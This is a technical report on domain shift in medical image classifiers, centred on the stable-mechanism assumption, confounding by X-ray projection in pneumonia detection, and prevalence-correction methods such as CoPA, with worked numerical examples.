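# The stable-mechanism assumption in domain shift, and what fails when confounders are omitted

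## Sites, labels and confounders: the background

Domain shift is a difference between the data a classifier is trained on and the data it is later used on. Hospitals are a much-studied example because they differ in their patients, equipment and routines, and a diagnostic model often has to work at a hospital that supplied none of its training data. One such model estimates from a chest X-ray whether a patient has pneumonia.

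Radiographers take frontal chest films in one of two projections. Patients who can get to the radiology department usually have a posterior-anterior (PA) film, in which a fixed machine sends the rays through the body from back to front. For patients too ill to move, staff bring a portable machine to the bed and take an anterior-posterior (AP) film, in which the rays go from front to back. The heart looks larger than it is on an AP film because it lies farther from the detector, and some portable machines print the word "PORTABLE" on the image.

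Projection is also associated with disease. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* (Yayan, 2026) compared 112,104 films from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of consolidation, an opaque patch of lung typical of pneumonia, were 3.27 times as high on AP films as on PA films. Yayan had no measure of how ill the patients were, so the figure reflects both that AP patients are sicker and that AP films look different.

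A model picks up this association because training lowers its average error on the training films, and any visible feature that goes with the label helps do that, even if it has nothing to do with lungs. Janizek, Erion and DeGrave (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, trained a network to tell AP from PA films by their pixels and reached an AUROC of 1.0. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is guessing.) The same kind of network recognised the patient's sex almost as well, at 0.9997. Yet when they trained a model to predict pneumonia, its scores carried information about projection but none about sex. In the Stanford training data, pneumonia was about equally common in men (2.39%) and women (2.42%) but appeared on 2.1% of AP films and 3.9% of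 PA films, so only projection helped the model predict it.

Those Stanford figures reverse the usual pattern, in which AP films show more disease. A model trained there therefore learns to lower its estimate of disease for AP films. At a hospital whose triage policy (its rules for deciding which patients go where) reserves the portable machine for the sickest, the model will underestimate the chance of disease in the patients who most need the diagnosis.

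Janizek and colleagues found that AUROC fell from 0.791 on new Stanford films to 0.703 on films from another hospital system. That drop alone doesn't show that projection was the cause, since hospitals differ in many other ways and the second collection came without projection labels. They therefore built four training sets of 20,000 Stanford films, each half AP and half PA with 5% pneumonia overall, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the projections. When both projections had the same pneumonia rate, the model's AUROC at the other hospital system was 0.651. It was 0.624 when the ratio between the rates was 2 to 1, 0.585 at 10 to 1, and 0.575 at 100 to 1.

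A model can predict a film's label from the hospital where it was taken. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, pooled films from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% carried a pneumonia label, with NIH films, where 1.2% did. Ranking the films by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. A network trained on the pool scored 0.931 on new films from the same two sources and 0.815 on films from Indiana. The confounding was worse in the training data for some COVID-19 detectors, where all the positive films came from one source and all the negatives from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such detectors and found that they lost half their predictive performance at new hospitals.

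The problem persists in newer models. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) reports signs that a current medical image model uses the type of X-ray machine as a cue for an enlarged heart, although the real cue may be a letter "R" in the corner of some films. Projection also remains a standard test case. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) uses ten training sets, ranging from one where 9.9% of AP films and 17.9% of PA films show pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) to one where 0.6% and 81.0% do.

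### Notation and Bayes' rule

In this example, the input X is the film, the label Y is whether the patient has pneumonia, the confounder Z is the projection, and the site E is the hospital. Textbooks usually define a confounder as a common cause of two other variables. The literature on domain shift uses the word more loosely, for any recorded variable that affects the input and is associated with the label. This includes cases where Y causes Z. For example, pneumonia can affect the projection by making a patient too ill to leave bed.

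P(Y) is the distribution of the label, or how common pneumonia is. P(Y|Z) is the conditional distribution, or how common pneumonia is among films with a given projection. A subscript marks the site, so P_e(Y|Z) is how common pneumonia is among AP films, or among PA films, at hospital e. This is called the conditional prevalence, and it depends directly on triage.

The quantity a doctor wants is P_e(Y|X,Z), the probability of pneumonia given this film and this projection at this hospital. One can split the joint distribution of film and disease, for a given projection, in two ways:

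P_e(X,Y|Z) = P_e(Y|X,Z) · P_e(X|Z) = P_e(X|Y,Z) · P_e(Y|Z)

Dividing by P_e(X|Z) gives Bayes' rule in the form that the later derivations use:

P_e(Y|X,Z) = P_e(X|Y,Z) · P_e(Y|Z) / P_e(X|Z)

The factor P_e(X|Y,Z) describes what films look like for patients with a given disease status on a given machine. The conditional prevalence P_e(Y|Z) describes the hospital's mix of patients. The denominator is the sum of the numerator over all values of Y, so it is the same for "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" and only makes the probabilities add up to one.

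### Covariate shift and label shift

If sites could differ in any way whatever, training data from one would say nothing about another. Two classical assumptions restrict the difference.

| | What changes between sites | What stays fixed | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y∣X) | Predicting taxi fares from distance under one tariff, in a district with longer trips |
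| Label shift | P(Y) | P(X∣Y) | Recognising flu from symptoms in winter and in summer: flu is commoner in winter, but its symptoms are the same |

Usage of these terms varies. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (2022), Schrouff, Harris and colleagues call any change in how the input arises from its causes a "covariate shift", and add the word "exclusive" for the narrow case in which only P(X) changes. This report uses the narrow senses.

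Neither assumption fits the X-ray case. Take label shift, which needs P(X|Y) to stay fixed. The films of pneumonia patients at a hospital are a blend of AP and PA films:

P_e(X|Y) = Σ_z P_e(X|Y,Z=z) · P_e(Z=z|Y)

Suppose one hospital uses a portable X-ray machine for nearly every pneumonia patient and another uses one for hardly any. Even if an AP film of a given condition looks the same at both hospitals, the mix of views among pneumonia patients differs, so P(X|Y) differs too.

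Covariate shift needs P(Y|X) to stay fixed. Since the projection is visible in the image, conditioning on the film also conditions on the projection, and by Bayes' rule the result contains P_e(Y|Z), which can differ between sites. The same faint shadow on an AP film is stronger evidence of pneumonia where portable machines are used only for the gravely ill. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, describes covariate shift as common in medical imaging because scanners, protocols and patient populations differ. That description holds only if the choice of scanner is unrelated to the disease. *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* (Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues, 2024) makes the same argument for demographic differences that affect both the diagnosis and the image.

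The overall frequency of pneumonia also varies, from 4.9% to 63.5% across the four collections of chest films in *Adapting to Shifting Correlations with Unlabeled Data Calibration* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Some of this spread must come from how researchers select films and handle labels, because the 63.5% comes from a subset of the same Stanford collection in which Janizek and colleagues found a frequency between 2% and 4%.

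### Causal graphs

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. A path is a route that follows arrows in either direction and visits no node twice. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rules for the three patterns that make up paths.

In a **chain**, A → B → C, A causes B, which causes C. For example, rain wets the road, and the wet road lengthens braking distances, so rain and braking distance are associated. Among equally wet roads, braking distance doesn't depend on whether the water came from rain or a burst pipe, so holding the middle variable fixed removes the association.

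In a **fork**, A ← B → C, A and C share the cause B. Hot weather increases both ice cream sales and sunburn, so the two rise together. The association disappears among days that are equally hot.

In a **collider**, A → B ← C, fixing the common effect B creates an association between its causes instead of removing one. For example, an empty tank and a flat battery can each stop a car from starting, and the two are unrelated across all cars. But among cars that won't start, a flat battery is much more likely if the tank is full. Fixing a consequence of the common effect, such as a call to the breakdown service, creates a weaker association.

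A set of variables *blocks* a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in the set, or a collider where neither the collider nor anything downstream of it is in the set. Otherwise the path is open. If the set blocks every path between two variables, they are independent given the set.

A chest film is a collider because disease and projection both affect how it looks. A wide heart shadow can come from an enlarged heart or from the magnification of an AP film. Someone who sees the shadow and then learns that the film is AP should think an enlarged heart less likely than before, even at a hospital that assigns its machines at random. Knowing the projection therefore helps in reading a film whether or not projection is correlated with disease.

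To represent several hospitals, we add the site E to the graph as a node. In the convention Schrouff and colleagues follow, an arrow from E to a variable means that the variable's distribution given its direct causes may differ between sites, and a missing arrow means that it is the same at every site. The site can be a hospital, but *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) also allows a period, a study or a combination of these. The X-ray graph has the arrows Y → X and Z → X because disease and machine both affect the film, and the arrows E → Y and E → Z because hospitals differ in patients and in triage. Y and Z are also linked. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning via Conditional Prevalence Adjustment*, allow this link to be a common cause, such as a risk factor that triage staff consider, or an arrow in either direction.

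Both classical assumptions fail in this graph. Label shift requires X to be independent of E given Y, but fixing Y leaves the path E → Z → X open. Covariate shift requires Y to be independent of E given X, and this fails even in a favourable case. Suppose pneumonia is equally common at every hospital, so that E → Y disappears, and hospitals differ only in which patients get the portable machine. The path E → Z ← Y is closed at the collider Z, but every classifier conditions on the film X, which is downstream of Z, and that opens the path. The same film then implies a different probability of pneumonia at two hospitals with identical pneumonia rates. Fixing both Y and Z blocks every path from E to X, and the stable-mechanism assumption starts from this.

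### Predicting a cause from its effect

What we can expect to stay fixed depends on whether a model predicts from cause to effect or from effect to cause. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) call prediction causal when the input causes the label. Their example is using the genomic sequence to predict how a cell will splice a gene's transcript. Prediction is anticausal when the label causes the input. For example, a person's intention to write a 7 moves the hand that produces the image, and a model must recover the 7 from that image. Diagnosis from an X-ray is also anticausal, because pneumonia clouds the lung and the cloud appears on the film.

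The central assumption is the independence of mechanism and input. The mechanism is the distribution of the effect given its cause, and the input is the distribution of the cause. The mechanism contains no information about the input, and a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other.

Suppose a thermometer hangs in a room whose temperature is equally likely to be anything from 10 to 20 degrees, and its error is equally likely to be anything up to one degree either way. A reading of 20.5 must come from a true temperature between 19.5 and 20, so the best estimate is 19.75. In a room that ranges from 10 to 30 degrees, the same reading could come from anything between 19.5 and 21.5, so the best estimate is 20.5. The thermometer is the same in both rooms, but the rule for estimating the temperature from a reading changes because it also depends on the room's range of temperatures.

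In causal prediction, where X causes Y, a change in P(X) gives no reason to think that P(Y|X) has changed. This is covariate shift. In anticausal prediction, where Y causes X, a change in P(Y) gives no reason to think that P(X|Y) has changed. This is label shift, and Bayes' rule then gives the new P(Y|X) from the old P(X|Y) and the new P(Y). More unlabelled inputs don't help in the causal direction, because P(X) contains no information about P(Y|X). *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) describes the resulting prediction that learning from unlabelled data should work for anticausal problems and fail for causal ones. Diagnosing disease from films is anticausal, so a hospital's unlabelled films, which come from both sick and healthy patients, can help estimate the proportion who are sick.

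Independence of mechanisms is an assumption that can fail. Schölkopf and colleagues point to earlier work by Amos Storkey on cases where the cause's distribution and the mechanism change together, for instance when someone selects the samples by a common effect of both variables. The causal direction can also be uncertain. The pneumonia labels in the big collections come from software that processes radiologists' reports. Y causes the film if Y means the infection, but the film causes Y if Y means that the report mentions pneumonia, and the radiologist's habits then become part of P(Y|X). *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) distinguishes annotation shift, a change in those habits, from prevalence shift, a change in how common the condition is. The distinction matters for the Mount Sinai figures. The software there counted a film as positive whenever the radiologist raised pneumonia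 as a possibility, a looser standard than at the NIH, so labelling probably accounts for some of the gap between 34.2% and 1.2%.

Schölkopf and colleagues considered only one cause and one effect, with no hidden third variable. A chest film (X) has at least two causes, the disease (Y) and the machine (Z). Methods that adapt a classifier to a new hospital by correcting frequencies extend the stable-mechanism assumption to both causes together. They assume that each hospital has its own P(Y,Z), but that the process by which disease and machine together produce a film, P(X|Y,Z), stays the same.

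## What the assumption says and what it does not

For any two sites a and b, the stable-mechanism assumption is the equality

P_a(X|Y,Z) = P_b(X|Y,Z)

Under the stable-mechanism assumption, the films of patients who share a disease status and a projection have the same distribution at both hospitals. Nguyen and colleagues, whose correction method CoPA (Conditional Prevalence Adjustment) relies on this equality, also write it in an equivalent form, as the conditional independence X ⊥ E | Y, Z. Someone who already knows the disease status and the projection learns nothing more about how the film will look from knowing the hospital.

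The equality must hold for the whole distribution, not just the average. If one hospital's portable machine gives equally bright but grainier films, the assumption fails. In *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms*, Choi (2026) states explicitly that readings from cheap air-pollution sensors must keep the same distribution, noise included, at a given concentration and in given weather.

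The equality does not constrain combinations of Y and Z that never occur at one of the sites. Nguyen and colleagues tested CoPA on ten collections of skin images, in which the share of melanomas ranges from 40.4% in one of the two Barcelona collections to a figure that rounds to zero in Massachusetts. This leaves almost no melanoma images from Massachusetts to compare with those from Barcelona. *Sparse Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (Tasche, 2023) therefore adds the condition that anything with probability zero in the training data must also have probability zero at the new site. Without this condition, two sites with no cases in common would satisfy the equality trivially.

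### What may change

At site e, the joint distribution of film, disease and projection is

P_e(X,Y,Z) = P(X|Y,Z) · P_e(Y|Z) · P_e(Z)

Only the first factor lacks a site subscript. Hospitals may differ in their share of AP films, P(Z), and in the conditional prevalence, P(Y|Z).

The causal direction between Y and Z may differ too, because the equality conditions on both, however they came to be associated. Nguyen and colleagues draw six graphs with the same mechanism for X. In four, a hidden common cause links Y and Z. The link is strong in one, absent in another and weak in a third, and in the fourth the overall frequency of the disease changes. In one of the remaining graphs Y causes Z, and in the other Z causes Y. According to Nguyen and colleagues, most earlier methods assume a strong link in training that vanishes at the new site. A new hospital is more likely to have a different triage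 policy than none, so a link that weakens is more realistic than one that vanishes.

An invented example shows how much this freedom allows. Two hospitals each X-ray 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have pneumonia and 200 get an AP film. A film either shows a shadow or doesn't. Among pneumonia patients, a shadow appears on 90% of AP films and 60% of PA films. Among the other patients, it appears on 30% of AP films and 10% of PA films. These four percentages are the mechanism, and they are the same at both hospitals. The hospitals differ only in who gets an AP film. Hospital A takes one for 80 of its 100 pneumonia patients, and hospital B for 20.

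| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a shadow, given pneumonia: P(X∣Y) | 84% | 66% |
| Chance of pneumonia, given a shadow: P(Y∣X) | 42% | 34% |
| Chance of pneumonia, given a shadow on an AP film: P(Y∣X,Z) | 67% | 25% |
| Chance of pneumonia, given a shadow on a PA film: P(Y∣X,Z) | 13% | 40% |

All three conditionals differ between the hospitals, even though the machines, the pneumonia rate and the share of AP films are identical. The change in P(Y|X,Z) is the easiest to overlook. Adding the projection as an input does not make a classifier transfer between the hospitals, because the correct prediction still depends on P_e(Y|Z), which is 40% for AP patients at hospital A and 10% at hospital B.

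### The density ratio

The assumption leaves a signature in the ratio between the two joint distributions. Write p for the training site and q for the new one. Then

q(x,y,z) / p(x,y,z) = [q(x|y,z) · q(y,z)] / [p(x|y,z) · p(y,z)] = q(y,z) / p(y,z)

The shared mechanism cancels, so the ratio depends on the label and the confounder but not on the film. In the example, hospital B has 20 pneumonia patients with AP films and hospital A has 80, a ratio of 0.25. The ratio is the same among those whose film shows a shadow (18 and 72) and among those whose film shows none (2 and 8).

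The converse also holds. Suppose that q(x,y,z) = w(y,z) · p(x,y,z) for some function w. Summing over x gives q(y,z) = w(y,z) · p(y,z), and dividing the first equation by the second gives q(x|y,z) = p(x|y,z). The density-ratio property is therefore equivalent to the assumption. Tasche proved this for a finite number of classes, and Choi uses the same cancellation for continuous outcomes. The cancellation lets correction methods adapt a classifier without modelling what a chest film looks like.

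### How it differs from its relatives

**Covariate shift** assumes that P(Y|X) stays the same. The two hospitals above satisfy the stable-mechanism assumption but violate covariate shift. An example from Choi, in round numbers, shows how covariate shift can hold while the stable-mechanism assumption fails. In the training data, the true pollution level averages 0 with variance 1, and the sensor adds noise of variance 1. In a new city, the readings average 2 with the same spread as before. If the sensor's response is stable, pollution must average 2 there. Under covariate shift, pollution averages only 1, and the sensor must have started to read one unit too high. The expected pollution level given a reading of x is x/2 + 1 in the first case and x/2 in the second. The readings have the same distribution in both cases, so we can't tell from them which assumption is right.

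Both assumptions can hold at once. If hospitals differ only in their share of AP films, P(Y|X,Z) stays fixed, which is covariate shift on film and projection together. Tasche shows that if P(X|Z), the distribution of films within each projection regardless of disease, is the same at both sites, then either both assumptions hold or neither does. This requires that the films of sick and healthy patients differ in distribution within each projection. P(X|Z) is a mixture of the sick and healthy distributions in proportions given by P(Y|Z), so if those distributions and their mixture are unchanged, the proportions must be too.

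**Label shift** is the special case in which Z is empty. The two hospitals violate it, since P(X|Y) is 84% at one and 66% at the other. Two sites can also satisfy label shift but violate the stable-mechanism assumption. Suppose two other hospitals have the same machines and triage, but one has swapped the codes for AP and PA in its records. P(X|Y) is the same at both, but P(X|Y,Z) differs because "AP" in one database means "PA" in the other.

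**Label shift on the pair (Y,Z)** treats disease and projection as one combined label with four values. Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022) call this the "expanded label shift assumption" in *Beyond Invariance*. It is the same equality as the stable-mechanism assumption. The two hospitals satisfy it but violate label shift on Y alone, while the swapped codes violate it but satisfy label shift on Y alone. Unlike CoPA, the method of Sun and colleagues needs Z only in training and infers the new P(Y,Z) from unlabelled inputs. They state that the assumption excludes any change in the inputs that doesn't come from a change in the frequencies of Y and Z. For example, a hospital would violate it by buying a new brand of detector while treating the same patients as before.

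**Sparse joint shift** comes from *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022). Under this assumption, the joint distribution of the label and at most m input features may change, but the distribution of the remaining features, given those and the label, stays the same. The paper's example is a model that predicts which customers will leave a company. Two years later, more customers leave in some states and fewer in others, but leavers from a given state have the same distribution of other features as before. With the state as Z and the other features as X, this is the stable-mechanism assumption.

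Choi fixes Z in advance, whereas Chen and colleagues assume only that some small set exists and search for it. If an analyst had named age as Z, the customer data would satisfy sparse joint shift (through the state) but could violate the stable-mechanism assumption for age. Sparsity matters because sparse joint shift would allow every possible shift if m equaled the total number of features.

Tasche proved that if sparse joint shift holds for one set of features, it holds for every larger set. This follows from the density ratio, since a function of the label and the state is also a function of the label, the state and age. Label shift is the case of the empty set, so it implies sparse joint shift for any set of features.

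Adding variables to Z can break the assumption. Nesting applies only to features already in the input, which move from X to Z when Z is enlarged. It doesn't cover adding a variable from outside the input. In the example of the swapped codes, the assumption holds for the film when Z is empty but fails once Z contains the recorded projection. Tasche's theorem doesn't apply there because label shift never held for the film and the code together.

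**Latent shift** replaces the recorded Z with an unobserved variable U and allows only P(U) to change. The idea goes back to *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (2022). *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (2026) states the condition as P(R|U) = Q(R|U), where P is the training distribution, Q is the new one, and R is any subset of the input X, the label Y and a proxy for U. P(X,Y|U) therefore stays fixed, and so do P(X|Y,U) and P(Y|U). The stable-mechanism assumption, with U in the role of Z, requires only P(X|Y,U) to stay fixed, so latent shift is the stronger assumption for the same variable.

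If U is the projection, the two hospitals violate latent shift, because pneumonia affects 40% of AP patients at one and 10% at the other. Letting U be how ill the patient is doesn't help, because when triage policies differ, equally ill patients get different machines and P(X|U) changes. Latent shift does hold if U is disease and projection together, but then it is label shift on the pair again.

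The reverse can happen when two hospitals have the same machines and triage policy but one sees more advanced disease. If U is an unrecorded grade of severity, latent shift can hold while P(X|Y,Z) differs between them. Latent shift also needs a support condition. Tsai and colleagues require every value of U at the new site to have occurred in training.

### An older question: which conditional is stable?

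Medical statisticians argued about this long before neural networks were trained on chest X-rays. A diagnostic test is usually measured by its sensitivity, the chance that a sick patient tests positive, and its specificity, the chance that a healthy patient tests negative. Both come from P(X|Y), where X is the test result and Y is whether the patient is sick. According to *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance*, Ledley and Lusted held that sensitivity and specificity depend on the pathophysiology of the disease and not on the population, which amounts to assuming label shift.

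Dawid (1976), in *Properties of Diagnostic Data Distributions*, took the opposite view. He called the emphasis on symptoms given disease "largely inappropriate" and argued that statisticians should study the probability of disease given symptoms, P(Y|X). One reason was selection bias. Suppose a clinic refers patients to a study according to their symptoms alone. Among patients with the same symptoms, referral is then unrelated to disease, so P(Y|X) is the same in the study as in the clinic. P(X|Y) differs because symptoms that prompt referral are over-represented among the sick patients in the study.

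Dawid's other concern was a population that changes. The probability of disease given symptoms does change then, but in many situations it does so in a simple way. Under the stable-mechanism assumption, Bayes' rule gives

log [P_e(Y=1|X,Z) / P_e(Y=0|X,Z)] = log [P(X|Y=1,Z) / P(X|Y=0,Z)] + log [P_e(Y=1|Z) / P_e(Y=0|Z)]

Only the last term depends on the site, and it doesn't involve the film. A logistic model predicts the left-hand side, so a change in prevalence changes only the model's constant for each value of Z. One can therefore follow Dawid in modelling P(Y|X,Z) and still rely on a stable P(X|Y,Z) to transfer the model to a new site, as CoPA does.

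Whether P(Y|X) or P(X|Y) is stable depends on what changes between sites. P(Y|X) stays the same if referral depends on symptoms, and P(X|Y) stays the same if the disease becomes more common. *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) gives a general rule. The analyst draws a causal graph and marks every arrow whose effect may differ between sites. The distribution of the label given some predictors is stable if the label's mechanism is stable and no open path from the predictors to the label contains a marked arrow.

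One example is a model of the risk of dying from pneumonia. It predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma than for others, because the hospital tended to send them straight to intensive care. That association depends on the hospital's admission policy. A model that also had intensive care admission as an input could make predictions that don't change with the policy.

This rule does not help with the chest films, because the label's mechanism varies between hospitals. Nguyen and colleagues handle this by giving the predictor the local prevalence P_e(Y|Z) as an input. The predictor then has to learn only the part that comes from the arrows Y → X and Z → X, which the assumption holds fixed.

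### Hard cases

Suppose a technician recalibrates a scanner, so that the same chest now gives a brighter image. If Z is only the projection, P(X|Y,Z) has changed and the assumption fails. If Z also contains the calibration setting, the recalibration changes only P(Z), which the assumption permits. Including the setting in Z helps only if the training data include labelled films taken at both settings, because the assumption gives no information about images taken at a setting that first appears at the new site.

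The same problem is worse with an ageing sensor, because the sensor is usually older in use than it was in training. Choi used five pollution sensors to predict carbon monoxide, with intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. When Choi created a shift artificially, by selecting hours according to their weather and carbon monoxide level, the corrected intervals contained the true value 90.1% of the time. From spring to autumn of the same year, they contained it only 70.8% of the time, compared with 75.1% without any correction. Between periods about a year apart, they contained it 49.1% of the time. The data's documentation mentions sensor drift, but Choi notes that poor overlap between the periods, a misspecified model or dependence between successive hours could also explain the failures.

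Another suspect is that Choi sorted the weather into only four classes, divided at 20°C and 50% relative humidity. Suppose the sensors respond in a stable way to pollution and exact weather V, and Z records only the class. Then

P_e(X|Y,Z) = Σ_v P(X|Y,V=v) · P_e(V=v|Y,Z)

If "warm" hours average 22°C in one season and 30°C in another, the last factor changes, and so does P(X|Y,Z), even though every sensor works as before. The assumption therefore requires both stable equipment and a Z that is fine-grained enough.

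The same formula applies to a disease whose severity differs by site, with severity in place of V. Clinicians call this the spectrum effect, and it is the main objection to Ledley and Lusted. In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) simulated a disease defined as having a trait, such as blood sugar, above a threshold, and a test that measures the trait with error. The test's errors occur among people near the threshold. In two populations where 20% had the disease, sensitivity was 85% in the one with many borderline cases and 98% in the one with few.

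Correcting for prevalence doesn't fix this. In another of their examples, a family doctor reads that a test for bacterial infection has a sensitivity and a specificity of 97%, measured on clear-cut hospital cases and controls. The doctor correctly allows for a prevalence of 10% and concludes that a patient who tests positive has a 78% chance of infection. In the general population, the test has a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, so the chance is 50%.

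Real tests sometimes show the effect too. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses that found sensitivity or specificity varied with prevalence in about one in three. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* adds evidence from detecting the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in tissue samples. The assumption can still hold despite differences in severity if Z records severity, or if Y is a grade of disease instead of a yes or no.

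Labels extracted from reports raise a different problem, because the assumption may hold for the true label Y and fail for the recorded label Y*. If labelling errors have nothing to do with the film once disease and projection are given,

P_e(X|Y*,Z) = Σ_y P(X|Y=y,Z) · P_e(Y=y|Y*,Z)

The last factor changes when hospitals use different labelling rules, as Mount Sinai and the NIH did. It also changes when they use the same rule but differ in prevalence. Suppose the same software correctly labels 90% of sick patients and 90% of healthy patients at two hospitals. Where half the patients have pneumonia, 90% of the films labelled "pneumonia" come from patients who have it. Where 5% have it, only 32% do. So the mechanism for the recorded label can change even when the mechanism for the true label is stable.

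The negative label can also differ in meaning between collections. Nguyen and colleagues used films labelled "No Finding" as the negatives in the NIH and Spanish PadChest collections, but they state no such rule for the Stanford films. If the Stanford negatives include patients with other lung diseases, "no pneumonia" means a clear chest in the first two collections and either a clear chest or another lung disease in the third.

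The last case is selection that depends on the image. Let S = 1 mean that a patient enters the data set. Among those who do,

P_e(X|Y,Z,S=1) = P(X|Y,Z) · P_e(S=1|X,Y,Z) / P_e(S=1|Y,Z)

If selection depends only on disease and projection, the two selection probabilities are equal and cancel, so the mechanism stays the same. Choi could therefore create a harmless shift by selecting on weather and carbon monoxide. If selection depends on the film, the probabilities don't cancel. Suppose 60 of 100 pneumonia patients have a clear shadow, and a hospital keeps only cases confirmed by a CT scan. It scans 90% of the patients with a shadow and 30% of those without, confirming 54 cases with a shadow and 12 without. A shadow then appears on 82% of the pneumonia films it keeps, instead of 60%. Begg and colleagues studied this bias for diagnostic tests in general and concluded that correcting it requires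 assumptions about how the clinic chose which cases to verify.

Image-based selection does no harm if every site selects by the same rule, because the distortion is then the same everywhere. If the rules differ but depend only on the film and the projection, P(X|Y,Z) changes but P(Y|X,Z) doesn't. In this situation, which Dawid described, covariate shift is the better assumption.

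## Correcting a classifier for a new site

A hospital can usually count its own patients more easily than it can collect thousands of labelled films. If the stable-mechanism assumption holds, those counts are enough to adapt a classifier that someone else trained.

### The correction formula

Bayes' rule, solved for the mechanism at any site e, gives

P_e(X|Y,Z) = P_e(Y|X,Z) · P_e(X|Z) / P_e(Y|Z)

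The assumption makes the left-hand side equal at the training site a and the new site b, so the right-hand sides are equal too. Rearranging for the prediction at b gives

P_b(Y|X,Z) = P_b(Y|Z) · [P_a(Y|X,Z) / P_a(Y|Z)] · [P_a(X|Z) / P_b(X|Z)]

The last bracket compares how common this film is at the two hospitals, among films with the same projection. Like the denominator in Bayes' rule, it doesn't depend on Y, so we can drop it and rescale the remaining products to add up to one:

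P_b(Y=y|X,Z) = P_b(Y=y|Z) · r_a(y) / Σ_y′ P_b(Y=y′|Z) · r_a(y′), where r_a(y) = P_a(Y=y|X,Z) / P_a(Y=y|Z)

The formula divides the old prediction by the old conditional prevalence, multiplies by the new one, and renormalises. Tasche proved it for any finite number of labels, generalising an older correction for label shift. For a continuous label, such as a pollution level, Choi uses the same formula with an integral in place of the sum. The formula doesn't include the new hospital's share of AP films, P_b(Z), because the projection of each film is known.

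Suppose X is just a flag that software sets when it detects an opacity, and consider only AP films. At both sites, the flag appears on 90% of the films of sick patients and 30% of the films of healthy ones. Half of the AP patients at site a are sick, but only 10% of those at site b are. At site a, a patient with a flagged film therefore has a 75% chance of being sick (0.45 out of 0.60). The correction for site b is as follows.

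| | Sick | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction at site a for a flagged film | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Divided by the prevalence at a (0.5 and 0.5) | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Multiplied by the prevalence at b (0.1 and 0.9) | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Divided by their sum (0.60) | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Counting patients at site b gives the same answer. Of 1,000 AP patients there, 100 are sick and 900 are healthy. 90 of the sick patients and 270 of the healthy ones have a flagged film, so 90 of the 360 patients with a flagged film are sick, or 25%.

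With two labels, this is the change in log-odds described earlier. In the example, it multiplies the odds of disease for every AP film by 1/9, which turns odds of 3 to 1 into 1 to 3. The correction therefore keeps AP films in the same order of suspicion but changes how they rank against PA films, which have their own constant.

The formula only rescales the classifier's probabilities, so a label given a probability of zero stays at zero at the new site, however common the disease is there. The corrected probabilities are also less reliable for labels that are very rare at the training site, because the formula divides by their prevalence there, and a small error in a very small prevalence can change the result a lot.

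### What stays the same between sites

When Nguyen and colleagues introduced CoPA, they called the ratio r "invariant across sites", which isn't quite right. In the example, the ratios for "sick" and "healthy" for a flagged film are 1.5 and 0.5 at site a, but 2.5 and 0.83 at site b. Both are larger at b by a factor of 5/3. This factor is the dropped bracket, and it arises because 60% of AP films have the flag at a and 36% at b. The proportion between the two ratios stays at 3 to 1, the same as the proportion between 90% and 30% in the mechanism.

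The missing factor doesn't change which label is most likely, which is all the CoPA derivation was meant to find, but it does change the probabilities. Without renormalising, the flagged film at b would get a 15% chance of disease instead of 25%. For a film without the flag, the product for "healthy" would be 1.575, which is too large to be a probability. In their 2024 paper on CoPA's successor, GPA (Generalized Prevalence Adjustment), Nguyen and colleagues include the renormalisation in the formula and justify it in an appendix, but they still describe the ratio as invariant.

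Renormalising also matters during training. The published pseudocode for CoPA multiplies the prevalence by the network's output and feeds the product into the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true label. The logarithm of a product is a sum, and the prevalence is fixed during training, so its term does not affect the network's weights. Followed as written, the pseudocode would therefore teach the network the ordinary prediction P(Y|X,Z), which still contains the old prevalence, and the correction at the new site would not remove it. If the product is first rescaled to sum to one, the prevalence affects the weights as it should. The GPA paper describes CoPA's training as maximum likelihood on this normalised formula.

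### CoPA: counting the new prevalence

CoPA needs the confounders of every film at every site, and an estimate of P_e(Y|Z) for each site. The estimate for the new hospital can come from a list of diagnoses and projections, without any films. Most hospitals could extract this list from their records.

Training has two stages. The first estimates the conditional prevalence at each training site. If Y and Z have only a few values, counting is enough. With several confounders, or a continuous one such as age, Nguyen and colleagues fit a small neural network for each site that predicts Y from Z. To keep a patient's own label from affecting the estimate for that patient, they split each site's data in half and use the network fitted on one half to estimate the prevalence for the other.

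The second stage trains one image network for all the sites. Its main part condenses the film into a short list of numbers. The network appends the values of Z, and a final layer produces one positive score per label. Training then multiplies the scores by the prevalence at the film's site and compares the result with the true label. At the new hospital, the image network stays the same and only the prevalence changes.

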